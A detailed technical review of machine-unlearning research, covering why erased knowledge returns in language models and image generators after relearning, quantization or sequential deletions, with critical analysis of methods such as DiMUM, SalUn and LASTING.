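Forgotten content can return even when the relearning data contains none of it, as it did in Xu and colleagues' runs with unrelated text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* recounts another case, in which researchers made a model forget a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*. The model reproduced the passage after it was fine-tuned on general descriptions of the characters.

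When training on new text restores forgotten knowledge, the text's topic appears to matter less than the BLUR benchmark suggested. BLUR compared relearning texts with high, medium and low relevance to the forgotten content, and the more relevant texts restored more. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* identifies two flaws in this comparison. The texts differed in length, so one pass through them meant different amounts of training, and BLUR measured recovery only at the end of the pass, although recovery rose and fell during it. With the same number of training steps for every text and the best score from each run, most of the relevant texts' advantage disappeared. For Harry Potter questions, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

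The paper's alternative explanation is similarity of sentence structure. To test it, Yoon, Hong, Jeung and No used a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters that had learned TOFU's 200 authors. They made it forget ten of them and then asked for those authors' full names, given details such as a birthplace and birth date. They compared two kinds of relearning data:

- Same topic: other questions about the ten forgotten authors, such as their birthplaces or genres.
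- Same structure: questions asking for the full names of different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember.

The similarity of two sentences was scored as 1 − *d*/*m*, where *d* is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one into the other and *m* is the length of the longer one. The average similarity to the target questions was 0.45 for the same-structure data and 0.23 for the same-topic data. An answer counted as recovered only if it contained the author's full name exactly.

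| Relearning steps | Same topic | Same structure | Retrained model, either dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The retrained model scored zero in both cases, so neither dataset taught the answers. The same-topic result is surprising because those questions often include the names the model was supposed to have forgotten. The experiment covers only ten forgotten authors, so one name moves the score by about ten points. But the same-structure data also restored more than the same-topic data after gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, which trains the model to diverge from its original predictions on the forget set.

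The knowledge probably comes back because unlearning suppressed the wrong words. TOFU's answers repeat a template, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. During unlearning, the model's error rose faster on the template than on the name. When the researchers supplied the template, the unlearned model completed it with the correct name about 90% of the time, with no further training. The model still had the names but had lost the usual way of starting the sentence. Training on the same sentence about other authors restored it.

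The same mechanism may explain part of Deeb and Roger's result, because the questions in T and V shared a format and the model had unlearned both. If so, training on T would mainly restore a general way of answering.

The evidence outside TOFU is less clear. A model that had unlearned Harry Potter trivia recovered after training on similarly worded questions about Frodo Baggins and Sherlock Holmes, but hardly at all after training on passages about Harry Potter, even though those contained answers to half of the test questions. Some scores ended up higher than before unlearning, which suggests that the training also made the model better at trivia in general, and there was no retrained model for comparison. In a test on biochemistry, text that kept its sentence structure but had key terms replaced with nonsense restored nearly everything, but it still named the enzymes in question, so it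 wasn't free of the topic. "Structure" here also includes a good deal of shared wording. The finding is best supported for forget sets in which many examples follow one template.

The proposed remedy is to vary the phrasing of the target questions before unlearning. GPT-4o rewrote the questions in many forms, which cut their similarity to the same-structure relearning data from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning on the varied questions, the names did not return during relearning. The success rate of supplying the template also fell, to 30% after 25 unlearning steps and to zero later. Forgetting took fewer steps and therefore did less damage. A combined score for performance on the retain set was 0.31, compared with 0.16 after unlearning on the original wording.

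This improvement takes little compute, and rewriting with the smaller Llama 3 8B worked nearly as well. However, the relearning data still used the old template. A stronger test would also fine-tune the model on questions about other authors in the new phrasings. Varying the wording is also harder when the forget set is a collection of scientific articles instead of a list of questions.

### Recovery through quantization

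Forgotten content can also return without any training when a model is quantized, which means its weights are stored at lower precision so that it takes less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested six variants of gradient ascent and NPO. With the four variants that protected the retain set, models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget before quantization, and 83% after quantization to 4 bits per weight.

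One of their tests used the Harry Potter novels as the forget set. The researchers gave each model the start of a passage and scored how closely its continuation matched the book, with 100 as a perfect match:

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
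| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changed predictions on the retain set | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

Quantization adds no data, so it can't have taught the models the novels, and the retrained model gained nothing from it. Recovery after quantization is therefore clearer evidence of leftover content than most relearning tests provide. Gradient ascent alone resisted recovery only because it had badly damaged the model, which also scored zero on questions about the retain set.

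The explanation is that rounding erases small edits. Quantization to *N* bits replaces a weight *w* with the nearest multiple of a step, Δ:

Q(*w*) = Δ · round(*w*/Δ), with Δ = max|*w*| / 2^(*N*−1)

Quantization rounds each weight to a multiple of a step, whose size is set by the largest weight in the block. If that weight is 200, the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes another weight in the block from 3 to 9. At 4 bits, both values round to 0, so the edit disappears. At 8 bits, they round to about 3.1 and 9.4, so the edit survives. *QUAIL* (2026) points out that edits smaller than half a step are at serious risk of disappearing. Some survive because the weight was already near a rounding boundary. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries, an edit of a hundredth of a step changes the rounded value of about one weight in a hundred.

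Unlearning edits are small because developers want to preserve the rest of the model. The unlearning benchmark that supplied the Harry Potter test uses a peak learning rate of 0.00001, a thirtieth of the rate used to train Llama 3 8B. Training on the retain set limits the changes further. When quantization removes most of the edits, the unlearned model becomes nearly the same as the quantized original, and the side effects of unlearning disappear too. In the gradient ascent run with the prediction penalty, the score on questions about the retain set rose from 33.7 to 51.3 after 4-bit quantization, so a developer who checked only general performance would think quantization had improved the model. The quantized original scored about the same, 50.5.

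Quantizing to 4 bits with either of two more advanced methods gave similar results on news articles. *DurableUn* (2026) reports the same pattern for seven unlearning methods on another Llama model, where the knowledge came back at 4 bits but quantizing to 8 bits had little effect. This failure can happen by accident, since a developer may test a model at full precision and then release a 4-bit version, or users may make one themselves.

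Larger edits help, but they also make the model worse at other tasks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate and changed only the parts of the network most involved in producing the forget set. With NPO, the 4-bit model's match to the novels fell from 66.0 to zero, while its score on the retain-set questions fell from 53.2 to 43.2. With gradient difference, the full-precision model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2. Results also depended heavily on the settings.

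Some newer methods better resist recovery through quantization. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 4 bits, though the model lost some general performance. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the match to forgotten news articles rose by only 4.7 points, to 5.8, and the score on questions about them rose by 9.4 points, to 28.8. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) supports the rounding explanation. It found that more edits reached at least half a 4-bit step when unlearning concentrated on selected layers than when it spread small changes over the whole model. Recovery through quantization therefore looks avoidable. But rounding doesn't target the forgotten content, so a model that withstands it may still fail a relearning test.

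Siddiqui and colleagues reduced the precision of small, unlearned image classifiers step by step and saw no recovery of the forgotten images. Accuracy on the forget set stayed level until about 8 bits, when the classifiers stopped working. Fine-tuning did restore the forgotten images in many of the same models, so recovery through fine-tuning and recovery through reduced precision must have at least partly different causes.

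Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that suppressed knowledge comes back in language models because of their size. A language model has far more weights than a small classifier, so unlearning can change its behavior while moving each weight only slightly, and rounding then returns the weights to their old values. The classifier has about 11 million parameters, and Siddiqui and colleagues mention language models with around 100 billion, but recovery also occurs in models with 8 billion.

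The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate size. The classifiers went through 100 passes of unlearning at a tenth of their original learning rate, a larger fraction than is usual for language models, and this alone could have produced larger edits. They also broke down at about 8 bits, a precision at which language models show almost no recovery either. Since the classifiers no longer worked at 4 bits, the two results conflict less than they seem to. Comparing the size of the edits with the rounding step in both kinds of model would be a more direct test.

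## Training an image generator to produce something else instead

Image generators, like language models, can regain erased content when they are fine-tuned on other data. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used open-weight generator, and then fine-tuned it on pictures of other celebrities. With one erasure method, EraseDiff, the share of generated pictures in which a classifier recognized the erased celebrity rose from 0% to 69%. *The Illusion of Unlearning* reports that erased content also returned after fine-tuning on general or unrelated prompts.

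Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* that most methods push a model away from its trained state without giving it a new one, so ordinary training returns it to its original state. Their method trains the model to produce different pictures for the erased prompts. It resisted relearning better than every method they compared it with, but they did not test relearning from examples of the erased content.

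### Two ways to make a diffusion model forget

To train a diffusion model, developers mix each training picture *x*₀ with random noise ε:

*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ) · ε

The number *a*ₜ shrinks as the step *t* grows. At small *t* the picture is still clearly visible, and at the largest *t* almost nothing but noise is left. The network receives *x*ₜ and a condition *c*, which is a class label or a text prompt, and estimates the noise. If ε̂(*x*ₜ, *c*) is its estimate, the training loss is:

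L = average of ‖ε − ε̂(*x*ₜ, *c*)‖²

The average runs over pictures, noise and steps. L(retain) and L(forget) are this same loss on the retain set and the forget set.

Yuan and colleagues reduce the methods that fine-tune a generator to two losses. The gradient-ascent loss is the counterpart of gradient difference in language models:

L(ascent) = β · L(retain) − L(forget)

The replacement loss instead teaches the model to treat an erased condition *c* as if it were a harmless one, *c*′:

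L(replacement) = β · L(retain) + average over the forget set of ‖ε̂(*x*ₜ, *c*′) − ε̂(*x*ₜ, *c*)‖²

In both, β sets how much the retain set counts. To erase Van Gogh's style, for example, a developer adds noise to a Van Gogh picture and trains the model to make the same estimate for "Van Gogh style" as it makes for "Abstractionism style". Most popular methods, including EraseDiff, SalUn and ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), use some version of this loss. SalUn changes only the model weights that matter most to the erased content, and ESD makes the model respond to the erased prompt as if it had received no prompt.

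### Why ordinary training would undo the erasure

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss until they reach a local optimum, where any small change increases the loss. Yuan and colleagues assume that the original model is at such a point. Unlearning should move it to another local optimum, where the loss on the retain set is also low but the erased content is gone.

They argue that neither loss can do this. The gradient-ascent loss has no lower limit, so it never settles. The replacement loss has a poor target at small *t*, where the noised picture is still obviously a Van Gogh and the model's estimate for "Abstractionism" isn't meaningful. That target also shifts during training because it comes from the network being trained. The retain term keeps the weights near their original values, so the model ends up close to its old optimum, at a higher loss. Any further training with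 the ordinary loss then lets it return to that optimum, even if the training pictures contain nothing of the erased content.

Suriyakumar and colleagues have a different explanation. They analyze a simplified linear diffusion model from which unlearning has completely removed a concept. If *C* is the set of directions that represent the concept, they prove that:

size of the fine-tuning gradient within *C* ≥ 2 · √(1 − *a*ₜ) · √γ

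γ measures how much the directions in the fine-tuning data overlap with *C*. They conclude that any overlap makes some return inevitable. The bound is too weak to prove this, because γ is the smallest overlap of any fine-tuning direction and is zero if even one direction misses the concept entirely. But the explanation is plausible, since pictures of different faces or vehicles have much in common. If it is right, a model could settle at a new optimum and still regain a concept from fine-tuning on similar pictures.

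### Pairing the erased prompts with other pictures

Yuan and colleagues call their remedy Diffusion Model Unlearning by Memorization, or DiMUM. It first builds a substitute dataset by pairing the forget set's labels or prompts with pictures from the retain set. Each training step then draws one batch from the retain set, with its true labels, and another from the substitute dataset. The loss is:

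L(DiMUM) = L(retain) + β · L(substitute)

Both terms are the ordinary training loss, whose target is the noise that was actually added. This target is fixed, so the model can converge. After enough steps, a model that has unlearned automobiles generates, say, birds when given the label "automobile".

The model is expected to resist relearning because of the retain term. A relearning test on the retain set minimizes L(retain), the same loss used in that term. At an optimum of L(retain), the average gradient on the retain set is zero, so more training on the same pictures wouldn't reduce the loss further. The argument also applies to other pictures with a similar distribution, but not to pictures of the erased content, on which the loss would be high and the gradient large.

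DiMUM uses no pictures from the forget set, which is useful when the pictures are illegal to keep, but it also means that no part of the loss directly targets the model's ability to draw an automobile. The training changes what the model draws when given the label "automobile", and the ability to draw one may fade only if the new training happens to overwrite the weights behind it. The unlearned model therefore resembles the altered Llama 2 model that described Harry Potter as a British actor. Yuan and colleagues also define success by outputs alone. The unlearned model should produce what the original model produced, minus the pictures with erased content, so suppressing the ability is enough to meet their definition.

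### Erasing a class of small pictures

In their first experiment, they trained a generator for a million steps on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They then made it forget one class at a time: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats or deer. They compared DiMUM with SalUn and with Sfront, which uses the gradient-ascent loss. After unlearning, they generated 1,000 pictures with the erased label, and a classifier recognized none of them as the erased class for any method.

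The relearning test, which they call DiMRA, trained each unlearned model for another 60,000 steps with the ordinary loss. They ran it once on the retain set and once on 9,000 pictures of the other nine classes that the model had never seen. This table gives the highest share of pictures that showed the erased class at any point in relearning, with the retain-set result before the slash and the result for unseen pictures after it:

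| Method and unlearning steps | Airplane | Automobile | Bird | Cat | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sfront, 2,000 | 97% / 37% | 96% / 64% | 100% / 97% | 99% / 92% | 100% / 100% |
| SalUn, 10,000 | 65% / 28% | 75% / 45% | 81% / 50% | 92% / 67% | 87% / 72% |
| SalUn, 20,000 | 19% / 4% | 37% / 14% | 54% / 31% | 81% / 69% | 66% / 46% |
| DiMUM, 10,000 | 26% / 6% | 41% / 26% | 57% / 28% | 72% / 49% | 63% / 43% |
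| DiMUM, 20,000 | 3% / 1% | 3% / 1% | 17% / 6% | 25% / 20% | 22% / 12% |

Sfront ran for fewer steps because it quickly ruined the generator. When it erased automobiles, the pictures became unrecognizable after about 2,000 steps. DiMUM also kept image quality best. The usual measure of quality, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, and a lower score is better. DiMUM's FID ranged from 14.7 to 17.5 across the five classes, compared with 16.0 to 21.5 for SalUn.

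After 20,000 steps of DiMUM, birds, cats and deer still returned too often to call the loss irreversible. Yuan and colleagues therefore doubled the unlearning to 40,000 steps, and the highest share then stayed below 6% for all three. This is their best evidence, because relearning restored little even though it ran 1.5 times as long as the unlearning.

The original model was trained for a million steps, so unlearning for 20,000 steps adds 2% to that number, and unlearning for 40,000 adds 4%. Each DiMUM step calculates two losses, so it may take about twice as much computation as an ordinary step, but the total is still far less than retraining would take.

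DiMUM's advantage over SalUn is smaller than it first appears. DiMUM after 10,000 steps did about as well as SalUn after 20,000, which suggests that much of the resistance to relearning came from longer unlearning, and that DiMUM roughly halved the time needed. SalUn was not run for 40,000 steps. No model was retrained without the erased class for comparison, so a return of 6% could already match what such a model would show after the same relearning, or it could be several times higher.

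### Erasing Van Gogh's style

The larger experiment used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had fine-tuned on UnlearnCanvas, a dataset of 20 kinds of object in 50 art styles. Yuan and colleagues trained it to unlearn the Van Gogh style, and for DiMUM they paired the Van Gogh prompts with Abstractionist pictures. To test relearning, they trained each model for 10,000 steps on synthetic pictures in the other styles.

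In this table, the percentage is the highest share of Van Gogh pictures during relearning, and the number in brackets is the FID before relearning. A picture counted as a Van Gogh if that style was among the classifier's top three predictions.

| Method | 1,000 unlearning steps | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA (replaces the style with a chosen alternative) | 100% (52.4) | 100% (56.8) | 99% (70.5) |
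| ESD | 100% (69.3) | 98% (67.4) | 91% (70.8) |
| EraseDiff | 100% (71.3) | 100% (62.7) | 98% (54.5) |
| SalUn | 78% (43.1) | 39% (41.1) | 9% (41.0) |
| SHS (changes the weights most sensitive to the style) | 60% (49.0) | 35% (45.7) | 12% (44.2) |
| DiMUM | 17% (42.7) | 2% (40.9) | 1% (48.1) |

Before relearning, no model produced more than 2% Van Gogh pictures, so all six methods would have looked nearly perfect in a test of outputs alone. About 400 relearning steps reversed CA, ESD and EraseDiff. DiMUM did best after 2,000 steps, when it had the lowest share of pictures returning to the Van Gogh style and the best image quality. Another 3,000 steps lowered that share by only one percentage point and made the pictures clearly worse. By then SalUn produced better pictures than DiMUM, and only 9% of its output returned to the Van Gogh style.

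Yuan and colleagues consider 1,000 or 2,000 steps reasonable because the fine-tuning on UnlearnCanvas took 20,000. The 2,000-step run is a tenth of that, a much larger fraction than in the CIFAR-10 experiment, and the 5,000-step run is a quarter. But Stable Diffusion could already imitate Van Gogh before the fine-tuning, and repeating the fine-tuning without his style would not remove that ability. The proper comparison is therefore with retraining Stable Diffusion itself, which would take vastly more computation.

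The pictures used for relearning came from the original model, which someone trying to reverse the erasure would not have. Yuan and colleagues assume that the unlearned model could supply equally good ones. This is doubtful for CA, ESD and EraseDiff, whose pictures had become noticeably worse, so the test may exaggerate how easy those three methods are to reverse. The assumption is more reasonable for DiMUM and SalUn.

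One style is also a narrow basis for conclusions about large generators. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) used one version of ESD to erase Van Gogh's style and golf balls from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Golf balls returned after fine-tuning on only 50 pictures of other things, while the style took several times as many. They suggest that a style depends on many parts of the network and an object on fewer. An object may therefore be a harder test for DiMUM. The classes that kept returning in the CIFAR-10 experiment were all objects, though that model was far smaller.

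### Whether a new optimum explains the result

To show that DiMUM had converged, Yuan and colleagues measured what share of pictures stayed in the Abstractionist style during relearning. The lowest share was 39% after 1,000 steps of DiMUM, 59% after 2,000 and 91% after 5,000. For SalUn, it was 9%, 9% and 40%. Models that kept the Abstractionist style tended to regain less of the Van Gogh style, and Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that convergence protects against relearning.

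This evidence is weak because the two measures partly overlap. A picture that still looks Abstractionist is less likely to look like a Van Gogh. Both measures also describe what happened during relearning, whereas convergence is a property of the model before relearning starts. The size of the gradient on the retain set at the end of unlearning would have measured convergence more directly.

Their own account of the 5,000-step run also conflicts with the explanation. They attribute its poorer image quality to the model's size, saying that 5,000 steps were too few for it to reach a new optimum on both losses. Yet only 2% of the Van Gogh style had returned after 2,000 steps. If the model had not reached a new optimum, that can't be what protected it. The SalUn result also conflicts with the explanation, because SalUn became much more resistant as unlearning went on even though its loss supposedly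 cannot settle.

A simpler explanation for both experiments is that a replacement becomes hard to undo once it has been trained for long enough, and DiMUM reaches that point faster because its target stays fixed. If so, DiMUM is better at overwriting, but the model may not have left its old optimum. Yuan and colleagues didn't measure the distance between the original and unlearned weights, so their results don't show whether the weights moved somewhere new or stayed close to where they began.

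### Relearning from the erased content

They deliberately left the erased class or style out of all their relearning data, to show that someone with no examples of the erased content could still bring it back. This makes a method's failure more striking, but it also makes the test easier to pass than a real attack, because anyone who wants Van Gogh pictures from a model can find a few Van Goghs to train it on.

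The theory behind DiMUM gives no reason to expect the model to resist fine-tuning on real Van Goghs. The model has learned to produce Abstractionist pictures for the prompt "Van Gogh style", so pairing that prompt with real Van Goghs would produce a large error and strong corrections. A parity test would take this model and one that had never seen a Van Gogh, fine-tune both on a few of his pictures, and compare how well they rendered other subjects in his style. Without such a test, it is unclear whether DiMUM removed most of what the model knew about the style or almost none of it.

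Other researchers have run tests with examples of the erased content. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) reintroduces an erased concept with only a few pictures, and reports that some unlearned models regain it especially quickly. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* attributes part of the problem to related harmless concepts that remain in the model, such as skin when nudity has been erased. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, with 30 training steps on 349 explicit pictures restoring a negligible amount of what its method had erased. But 30 steps is very few compared with the 10,000 that Yuan and colleagues used.

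### Reaching the content without its label

Yuan and colleagues tested for automobiles only with the label "automobile", and for Van Goghs only with prompts that named him. DiMUM should do best on these tests, since it works by changing what those words produce. A model could pass them and still be able to draw the same pictures from other inputs.

UCE edits the weights linking text to pictures so that an erased concept leads to a more general one. Yuan and colleagues left it out because they class it as a filter. In Suriyakumar and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning raised the share of pictures showing an erased object from 2.3% to only 3.0%. But Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, searched for artificial inputs that would make unlearned models produce the erased content. With UCE, plain prompts produced it 4.4% of the time, and the artificial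 inputs did so 71.2% of the time. Some of that may be new learning, because the search uses example pictures, but the same search succeeded only 0.6% of the time on a model unlearned by gradient ascent.

Lu and colleagues distinguish between avoidance, in which a model steers away from a concept it can still draw, and destruction, in which it loses the ability to draw it. No single test reliably separated the two. With STEREO, a method designed to resist hostile prompts, the erased content appeared 0% of the time on plain prompts and 6.3% on the artificial inputs. It appeared 21.2% of the time when the original model carried out the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the STEREO model finished the picture. The methods that best resisted these tests also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. Only 52% of pictures of those concepts were recognizable after gradient ascent, compared with 75%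 after UCE. DiMUM hasn't been tested this way, so its high scores could reflect either avoidance or destruction.

Erased content can even appear when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Suriyakumar and colleagues erased several objects, including automobiles, and fine-tuned the model on other objects. Some prompts for an airplane, which the model was supposed to keep, then produced an automobile. This happened with four of their seven methods, including UCE. A test that looks for automobiles only when the prompt asks for one would miss it. Results can also depend on the random noise a picture starts from. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) finds that a prompt that looks safe in one trial may produce the erased concept in another.

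Standard benchmarks don't yet fill these gaps. The software library *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, September 2026) compares twelve methods on nine measures. Three of the measures use hostile prompts, but none involves further training, and DiMUM isn't among the methods.

### Deleted photographs that reappear

A model can relearn deleted data even when no one intends it to. A developer who receives deletion requests one after another keeps training the same model, and each new deletion may undo earlier ones. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with individual photographs in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*.

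They started with a generator trained on 30,000 pictures of celebrities' faces and deleted 300 of them in sequence. None of the 300 was in the retain set, so no later step trained the model to reproduce a deleted photograph. After each deletion, and again at the end, they added noise to the deleted photograph and had the model restore it. A photograph counted as remembered if a copy-detection program scored the result's similarity to the original at 0.7 or more. The main measure is the share of initially forgotten photographs that the final model remembered.

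They also tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 30 pictures it was known to reproduce from certain prompts. In this test, they counted a picture as forgotten under a prompt only if none of 16 attempts produced a copy.

| Method | Faces: returned after 300 deletions | Stable Diffusion: returned after 30 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff | 53.9% | 31.3% |
| Prompt-Free (trains on an edited version of the photograph) | 52.3% | 10.2% |
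| ReTrack (redirects the model toward similar retained pictures) | 49.8% | 6.9% |
| FU (limits how far the model's outputs may change) | 19.1% | 31.3% |
| SISS (balances forgetting against the retain set) | 7.9% | 22.4% |
| LASTING (Kim and colleagues' own method) | 3.1% | 5.9% |

The faces test helps the model a great deal by starting it from a noised photograph that still shows part of the face. Someone trying to recover a stranger's deleted picture would not have that photograph. When Kim and colleagues started from a noisier copy, EraseDiff's rate of return fell from 59.8% to 17.1% and FU's from 37.1% to 5.8%. The test also had no retrained model for comparison, so it does not show how well a generator restores a face it has never seen. The Stable Diffusion results are better evidence that deleted pictures return, because that model received only a prompt.

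To predict which photographs would return, Kim and colleagues looked at nearly identical versions of each one. They searched for the version that the model could denoise best, without changing any color value by more than 4 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. If L(*a*) is the model's error on the deleted photograph and L(*a*′) its error on the version they found, then:

recovery accessibility = (L(*a*) − L(*a*′)) / L(*a*)

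A high value means the model does badly on the exact photograph but still handles a near-copy well. Among photographs that counted as forgotten, those that returned within the next 30 deletions tended to have higher values. When one photograph that returned was compared with one that didn't, the one that returned had the higher value 67% to 75% of the time, depending on the method. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The measure is useful for spotting risky deletions, but not accurate enough to certify that any particular photograph is gone.

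LASTING uses the same search during unlearning. Before each update, it finds the nearby version of the photograph that the model denoises best and applies the deletion to that version instead of the photograph itself. Adding it to SISS reduced average recovery accessibility by 38%, and by 83% for the most vulnerable 5% of the photographs. In a run with 200 deletions, 2.5% of photographs returned with LASTING, 5.5% with ordinary SISS, and 23.7% when the deletion used a random nearby version instead of the one found by the search. Each deletion took 960 seconds with LASTING instead of 258.

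Kim and colleagues also gave SISS more training steps, to match LASTING's computing time. Forgetting looked much better at first, with average similarity just after deletion falling from 0.28 to 0.07. But by the end of the sequence, 31% of the photographs had returned, compared with 9.7% in the ordinary SISS run and 2.3% with LASTING. By contrast, longer unlearning made erasure last for DiMUM and SalUn.

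Yuan and colleagues' diagnosis could explain this difference. SISS pushes the model to forget with the same strength at every step, however much it has already forgotten, so extra steps don't bring it closer to settling. But the longer run also included more training after each deletion, which gave photographs deleted earlier more chances to return. Testing DiMUM on the same sequence would not resolve this, because DiMUM needs labels or prompts to pair with other pictures, and the face generator takes neither.

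## Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues measured how far unlearning moved the weights of their small image classifiers, which Yuan and colleagues did not do for their image generators. The models that regained the least of the forgotten content were generally those whose weights had moved farthest from the original model's. Siddiqui and colleagues then designed three methods that increase this distance on purpose, and two of them resisted relearning much better than earlier methods did. But a network's weights can move a long way without changing what it computes, so distance alone can't explain the resistance.

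### Forgetting 500 unusual pictures

In the main experiments, Siddiqui and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, for 300 passes through CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures per class. They then made it forget 500 pictures. In one version all 500 were airplanes, and in another they came from every class.

Siddiqui and colleagues chose the pictures that classifiers get right least consistently, according to a published score. A model usually gets such a picture right only if it trained on it, so high accuracy on these pictures can reveal leftover influence. In this respect they resemble Deeb and Roger's historical dates, which a model can't work out from other dates. Typical airplanes wouldn't work, because even a retrained model recognizes them, as it does the correctly labeled cat photos. A random sample would have the same problem, since most pictures in a class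 are typical.

The retrained model classified slightly under half of the unusual airplanes correctly. Several unlearning methods lowered the original model's accuracy to about the same level. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models for ten passes on the retain set alone. The retrained model stayed near 50%, but models unlearned with SCRUB, Random Relabeling and Circuit Breakers rose to nearly 100%, so all three methods miss relearning parity by about 50 points. Random Relabeling gives each picture in the forget set a new random label at every step, and Circuit Breakers pushes the network's internal activity on the forget set away from its original state.

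The contrast was even clearer when the forgotten pictures came from all ten classes. The retrained model's accuracy on them stayed very low even when the relearning data included 100 of the 500, because learning one odd picture does little to help a model classify another. Many unlearned models again reached almost 100% accuracy.

When Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned a SCRUB model on pictures it had never seen, it recovered somewhat less than it did with the retain set. Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern in image generators. Training on familiar examples may restore some of the network's original state, including the parts it used for the forgotten examples.

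A simple version of membership inference, a common privacy test, failed to detect that the SCRUB model could recover nearly everything it was meant to forget. A developer who relied on the test would have approved the model. Membership inference tries to tell from a model's outputs whether a picture was in its training data, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The simple version was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 52.2% for the retrained model.

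### Measuring the move

Weight distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, calculated over millions of weights instead of two or three coordinates. If θ₀ stands for the original model's weights and θᵤ for the unlearned model's, then:

distance = √( Σᵢ (θᵤ,ᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)² )

Linear mode connectivity concerns the models that lie between these two. Mixing their weights in varying proportions gives a straight line of models:

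θ(*t*) = (1 − *t*) · θ₀ + *t* · θᵤ, with *t* running from 0 to 1

The two models are linearly connected if performance stays high all along the line between them. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, give the condition as L(θ(*t*)) ≤ (1 − *t*) · L(θ₀) + *t* · L(θᵤ) for every *t*, where L is the model's loss. A stretch where the loss rises above this limit is called a barrier.

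In Siddiqui and colleagues' classifiers, SCRUB, Random Relabeling and Circuit Breakers moved the weights only a short distance. Two older methods, Catastrophic Forgetting and L1 Sparse, moved them farther and resisted relearning better. Catastrophic Forgetting trains on the retain set with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. L1 Sparse uses a penalty that pushes many weights to zero. Training on the retain set without weight decay or the L1 penalty did not make the model forget.

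Barriers followed a similar pattern. A barrier separated the original and retrained models, although both had started from the same random weights. Catastrophic Forgetting and L1 Sparse also produced barriers, while SCRUB did not. Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that distance was the more reliable predictor, mainly because a model unlearned with one of their own methods regained much of the forgotten content despite a large barrier. They compared only about a dozen methods, ran each once, and didn't report a correlation.

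### Moving the weights on purpose

Siddiqui and colleagues tested three ways of separating the unlearned model from the original.

Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then trains the model on the retain set. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the noise alone moves the model a distance of about 0.02 × √11,000,000 ≈ 66.

Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set while directly maximizing the distance from the original weights. Like Weight Distortion, it never uses the forget set. Both methods rely on the retain set to restore what the developer wants to keep. The model should lose the unusual pictures because nothing in the retain set supports them.

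Connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT) builds a barrier. Its loss is:

L(CBFT) = L(retain, at θ) − 0.001 · L(retain and forget, at the midpoint between θ and θ₀)

The first term of the training objective keeps the unlearned model accurate on the retain set. The second makes the model halfway between the unlearned and original weights perform as badly as possible, and the method drops this term once that midpoint model's loss exceeds 50.

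CBFT resisted relearning less well than the other two methods on CIFAR-10. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest this is because it acts on the network's outputs and affects the weights only indirectly. Its models did end up relatively close to the original. There may be a second reason. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), which introduced CBFT, found that a simple curve with no barrier can connect two models even when the straight line between them crosses one. The paper did not study unlearning, but relearning doesn't have to follow a straight line either, so it may go around the barrier.

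This table compares Weight Distortion with Catastrophic Forgetting on unusual CIFAR-10 pictures, after relearning on the retain set alone:

| Method | Passes of unlearning | Forget set: unlearned → relearned | Test set: unlearned → relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 1 | 100.0% → 100.0% | 93.8% → 93.7% |
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 10 | 94.5% → 99.3% | 92.5% → 93.4% |
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 50 | 60.0% → 82.2% | 90.3% → 93.1% |
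| Catastrophic Forgetting | 100 | 41.8% → 66.1% | 88.2% → 92.8% |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 43.5% → 61.1% | 84.5% → 90.1% |
| Weight Distortion | 10 | 52.8% → 61.4% | 86.3% → 89.9% |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 45.8% → 58.6% | 86.0% → 89.6% |

Weight Distortion was nearly as resistant after one pass of unlearning as after 100. If it needed all 100, it would save little time over retraining, because 100 passes took about two and a half hours and training the original model took three.

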